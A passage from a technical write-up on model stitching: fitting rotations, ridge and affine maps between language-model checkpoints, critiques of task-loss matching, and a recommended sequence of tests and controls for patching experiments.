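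$$C = \sum_i (h_i^F - \mu_F)(h_i^B - \mu_B)^\top = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad Q = UV^\top$$

In the earlier example of four tokens rotated by a quarter turn, $C$ has the rows (0, −2) and (8, 0). Its singular values, 8 and 2, differ because the tokens vary more along one axis than the other. Replacing both with 1 gives the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the quarter turn.

The usual way to fit an affine map is ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty $\alpha\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ on large weights. With $C_B = \sum_i (h_i^B - \mu_B)(h_i^B - \mu_B)^\top$, the solution is

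$$W = C\,(C_B + \alpha I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \mu_F - W\mu_B$$

This penalty is a poor choice for a base model and its fine-tuned version. It pulls $W$ toward zero, so the map erases any direction that doesn't vary in the fitting text, even if both checkpoints use that direction in the same way. Penalizing $\lVert W - I\rVert_F^2$ instead gives $W = (C + \alpha I)(C_B + \alpha I)^{-1}$, which leaves such directions unchanged. Adding $\alpha I$ to $C$ before the decomposition does the same for the Procrustes map. Both maps then differ from the identity only where the fitting data support a difference.

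Regression also shrinks whatever it can't predict well. If an affine map explains half of the variance in the receiver's activations, its output has about half the normal variance, so the receiver's later layers get a weaker signal than usual. A rotation preserves the total variance, even when some of that variance ends up in the wrong direction.

### How much text a map needs

Each token supplies 4,096 equations, so determining an affine map's 16.8 million values takes at least 4,097 tokens. With fewer, the map can fit almost anything. For example, it could map the base model's activations for 4,000 tokens exactly onto the fine-tuned model's activations for 4,000 different tokens. Adding tokens reduces this overfitting gradually. For two unrelated sets of random $d$-dimensional vectors, an affine map fitted without regularization appears to explain about $d/n$ of the variance on the $n$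 tokens used to fit it, which is half with 8,192 tokens and 4% with 100,000. On new tokens, the map fitted to 8,192 would have about twice the squared error of a constant guess.

A rotation has half as many free values as an affine map but needs nearly as many tokens, because later tokens add less information than earlier ones. Rotations preserve angles, so once $Q$ is fixed for some directions, part of what it does to the next one is already determined. After 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million of the 8.4 million values are still free. Rotations can also fit unrelated data. A few hundred random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length, so some rotation will carry them quite closely onto any other such set.

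*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) points out that the data determine a Procrustes fit only within the subspace that the fitting activations span. The standard calculation still returns a rotation of the whole space, but the part outside that subspace is arbitrary. This does little harm when the networks were trained separately, since the identity map would also be wrong there, but it could scramble thousands of directions that already matched between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

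An underdetermined map can still do well on a simple test. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted linear maps between every ordered pair of five models. Each map had up to 4.2 million values, fitted from only 128 examples. The researchers then mapped held-out examples and checked whether each one landed closest to its match among 32 candidates in the other model. At the final layer, this happened 70 to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The models must therefore arrange these inputs in related ways. But picking one example out of 32 is much easier than producing a state that another model's later layers can use.

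Held-out tests should use whole documents that were not used in the fit, since tokens from one document resemble each other. They should also include a simpler map for comparison. In *Rotate2Think*, Sharma and colleagues fitted a rotation from a model's average state on a prompt to its average state while reasoning about it. The predicted vectors had a cosine above 0.96 with the real ones. However, the vectors in each set had an average cosine of about 0.93 with their own mean, so always predicting that mean would have scored nearly as well.

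### A fitted rotation between base and instruction-tuned models

Zhou provides the most direct test for a base model and its fine-tuned version, as a check on the four-cell test. The four-cell test measures an interaction, $C$ in the earlier notation, which is how much more the fine-tuned late layers do with the state from their own early layers than with the base model's state. If the interaction arose because fine-tuning had rotated the residual stream, undoing the rotation should remove it. In the earlier toy example, where rotation alone produced an interaction of 2, a correct map would reduce it to zero.

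For each of five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Zhou fitted a centered Procrustes map on half of the prompts and repeated the test on the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 logits without the map and 1.615 with it, and it stayed positive in all five pairs.

This rules out a single rotation of the whole stream as the main cause of the interaction at that depth, but not changes that one rotation can't describe, such as stretching or a rotation that affects only certain token positions. A few low-variance directions could also have rotated without affecting the fit much, even if later layers depend on them. An average over five pairs could hide a small improvement in one pair and a small loss in another.

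Zhou doesn't state how many activation vectors went into each fit. One vector from each of about 300 prompts would have left nearly 3,800 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions undetermined, but using every token would probably have supplied enough data. The stable result is somewhat reassuring, since an arbitrary rotation of thousands of directions would probably have changed the interaction a lot. It would still be useful to know how far each map was from the identity and whether it lowered the error on held-out activations.

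Other hybrids of related checkpoints have given similar results. For example, putting the first 16 layers of OLMo 2's base model under the fine-tuned model's upper layers restored the base model's performance on Laubrock's textbook summaries without a learned map.

### Models of different sizes and families

If two models have residual streams of different widths, the identity map isn't even defined. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, therefore trained affine maps between smaller and larger members of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. One map, $T_\uparrow$, goes from the small model to the large one and the other, $T_\downarrow$, goes back. They trained the two together to minimize

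$$\lVert T_\uparrow h^s - h^g\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow h^g - h^s\rVert^2 + \alpha\left(\lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow h^s - h^s\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow h^g - h^g\rVert^2\right)$$

where $h^s$ and $h^g$ are the small and large models' activations for the same token. The last two terms encourage the maps to undo each other. The table gives the next-token loss on web text, where lower is better.

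| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small early layers, large late layers | Large early layers, small late layers | Small model after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

The hybrids could clearly use much of the mapped information, but none of them beat the small model on its own. Mapping the small model's state into the large model's space and back barely reduced performance, but only the hybrids test whether the large model's layers can use the mapped state. A map could place that state in directions the large model never uses and still recover it perfectly on the way back.

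An SAE moved between models with these maps performed much worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because its features could span only as many dimensions as the small model has. Using it as a starting point for further training, though, cut the compute needed to reach high levels of explained variance by 30 to 50% in the Pythia pair. Steering vectors that switch the response to another language transferred well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

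Models from different families need a map even if their widths match. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted ridge maps for all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used the last-token activations of 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and chose the ridge penalty on 3,200 more. Two 2025 papers they cite, by Bello and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, had already used affine maps and autoencoders to move steering vectors between models of different sizes and families.

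When a map stretches space, steering vectors, which are added to the stream, have to be converted differently from classifier directions, which are used to read from it. Suppose the second model represents everything as the first does, except that its first coordinate is twice as large. Adding (1, 1) to the first model's state then corresponds to adding (2, 1) to the second's. But a classifier that sums the first model's two coordinates has direction (1, 1), and the equivalent classifier for the second model has direction (0.5, 1). In general, the forward map converts steering vectors, and the transpose of the reverse map converts classifier directions. The two rules give the same result when the map is a rotation.

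Classifiers for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance after Sadeghi and Becker used learned maps to move them between models. Steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect and did worse than the matching classifier in 11 of 12 cases. These cases aren't independent, since they involve only three models and two concepts. Some of the loss could come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on held-out neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts used for the two concepts. Llama's map was fitted on about three examples per dimension of the residual stream, so noise in the fit may account for part of that.

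More flexible maps don't always help. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* needed a rotation to align separately trained models of different languages, and neither an affine map nor a small neural network was better at finding translations. *BridgeKV* (2026), which translates key-value caches from a larger model to a smaller one, found that more flexible maps and lower error on the cached values didn't reliably improve the smaller model's output. Matching the cached values was still essential as a first stage of training. Without it, overlap with the reference answers on one test fell from about 65 to between 24 and 28.

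### Training the map on the receiver's output

All the formulas so far choose the map by comparing activations, an approach called direct matching. The alternative, task loss matching, freezes both halves of the hybrid and trains only the map $S$ between them, so that the hybrid's output comes out right:

$$\min_S \sum_x \mathrm{CE}\big(y(x),\; G_R(S(F_D(x)))\big)$$

Here $F_D$ is the donor's lower part, $G_R$ is the receiver's upper part, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for predictions. The target $y(x)$ can be the correct label or the unmodified receiver's output.

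Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two approaches on image classifiers trained from different random starting points. Without a map, hybrids of two kinds of network had average cross-entropies of 7.0 and 4.7 on a ten-category task, worse than the 2.3 they would have scored by giving every category equal probability. With task loss matching, ResNet-20 hybrids came close to the original accuracy at most layers. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at others.

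One explanation for the gap is that direct matching is too strict, because it gives an error in any direction the same weight, whether or not later layers use that direction. But a map trained on the output might also do better because it performs part of the task itself, and several later papers found evidence that such maps do part of the task.

Hernandez and colleagues had already reported in *Model Stitching* (2022) that stitches between distant layers could reach high accuracy. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Balogh and Jelasity devised a simpler check. They joined each layer of a network to every layer of the same network and tested whether each layer matched itself best, as it should. Task loss matching passed this test for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer, while direct matching passed it for every layer. Balogh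 and Jelasity attribute the failures to maps that produce activations unlike those the receiving network normally receives, but that happen to lead to the right category. They recommend direct matching.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) made the case with models that couldn't have shared the relevant information. They trained one network to classify plain patches of color and another to classify gray handwritten digits. They then joined the color network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers with a map trained to assign each color to one of the ten digits. The hybrid scored 100% at every layer they tried, although its inputs contained no digits. They also fed random vectors, scattered around one center per category, into a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. At the later layers, accuracy was 97 to 100%, compared with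 76% for that network on its own task. At the earliest layers, it was below 5%.

Geometry explains much of this. An affine map in $d$ dimensions can send up to $d + 1$ points in general position anywhere. Ten categories have ten centers, and these networks have at least 64 channels per layer, so a map can send every center to where the receiver represents the corresponding category, whatever the categories were in the donor. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues joined a digit classifier to itself and trained the map so that the combined network would label every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9 and so on. This worked well, especially in the later layers.

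A trained map's failure is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues note that it may fail because either no good linear map exists or training didn't find one.

### Does direct matching avoid the problem?

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) responds that the fault isn't specific to task loss matching. The paper joins a network trained to classify pictures by a colored pixel to one trained on their ordinary content. Every method tested, including direct matching, rated the two as highly similar in the deep layers. Direct matching therefore passes Balogh and Jelasity's check but can still rate networks as similar when they rely on different features.

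They fix this by changing the data used to fit the map. They start from random noise and adjust it until the donor's lower layers give it almost the same state as a real picture. For the network that uses only the colored pixel, the resulting picture can be noise everywhere else. They fit the map on these artificial pictures, using the receiver's response to them as the target, and test it on real ones. If the receiver uses the same features as the donor, it responds to the artificial picture as it would to the real one, and the map is fitted correctly. Otherwise, the receiver responds to the artificial picture as noise, and the map is fitted to the wrong target. With this test, the apparent similarity between the two networks quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper.

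Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity for checking their method. Their study covers only image classifiers, and the other critiques are also based mainly on image networks. The hybrid is less likely to pass a test of ordinary language modeling by accident, because it has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens in many different contexts. But many patching experiments measure a single behavior with two or three possible outcomes, which makes them more like the ten-category tasks.

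The invented-code experiment shows how this could go wrong with two checkpoints of one language model. The base model's state contains the fact that the prompt includes "::DAX::", but not that this code asks for XML. If we fit an affine map on prompts that contain the codes, it can learn to add the XML signal whenever the code is present. The patched model would then answer in XML, and we might conclude that the base model's state already contained the request in different coordinates, when in fact the map had learned what fine-tuning taught the early layers. Direct matching on those prompts would have the same effect, because the fine-tuned activations used as targets contain the XML signal.

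These concerns don't apply to stitches that use the identity map, which has nothing to train and so can't convert one kind of information into another. Their results can still be misleading for other reasons, for example when the patched state has no effect on the receiver's output.

### An order for the tests

The safest procedure is to start with the identity map and allow more freedom only when the data call for it:

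1. Patch the receiver's own state back into it. This should reproduce its normal output.
2. Patch the donor's state with the identity map, in both directions. Record the loss on ordinary text as well as the behavior under study.
3. Fit a mean shift, then a rotation, then an affine map, on neutral text that has nothing to do with the behavior. Match activations rather than outputs, and penalize distance from the identity.
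4. Compare the maps on held-out documents, by their error on the receiver's activations and by the loss of the patched model. Keep the simplest map unless a more flexible one does better by more than the variation between different splits of the data.
5. Freeze the chosen map before testing it on the behavior. Also measure how well it fits activations on the behavior's own prompts, since a map fitted on neutral text may not cover them.
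6. Run the controls. Feed the map the donor's activations for unrelated text, which should destroy the effect. Refit it on deliberately mismatched tokens, much as Murphy and Brostow did with words, to see how good a fit chance alone can produce. Then fit the same kind of map from the receiver to itself, which should change almost nothing.

The last control is especially important for anyone who trains on the output. When Smith and colleagues joined a network to itself through a trained map, the network's accuracy rose, so the map must have been doing some of the classification.

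The mean shift is the simplest map to fit, but it needs care. Researchers also steer models by adding a constant vector, so a shift fitted on neutral text could carry over a general change in the model's behavior, such as a tendency to answer like an assistant. Studies should therefore show results with and without the shift side by side.

If a mean shift is enough, the two checkpoints can still share a basis. If only a rotation works, they share a geometry but not a basis, and patching activations without a map would have been misleading. If an affine map does better than both, this suggests that fine-tuning also changed the relative strength of some directions or mixed them together. However, the improvement could come from the affine map having more free parameters, so this result needs the controls most. If every map fails, the donor may lack the information, or the fit may have missed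 the directions that matter.
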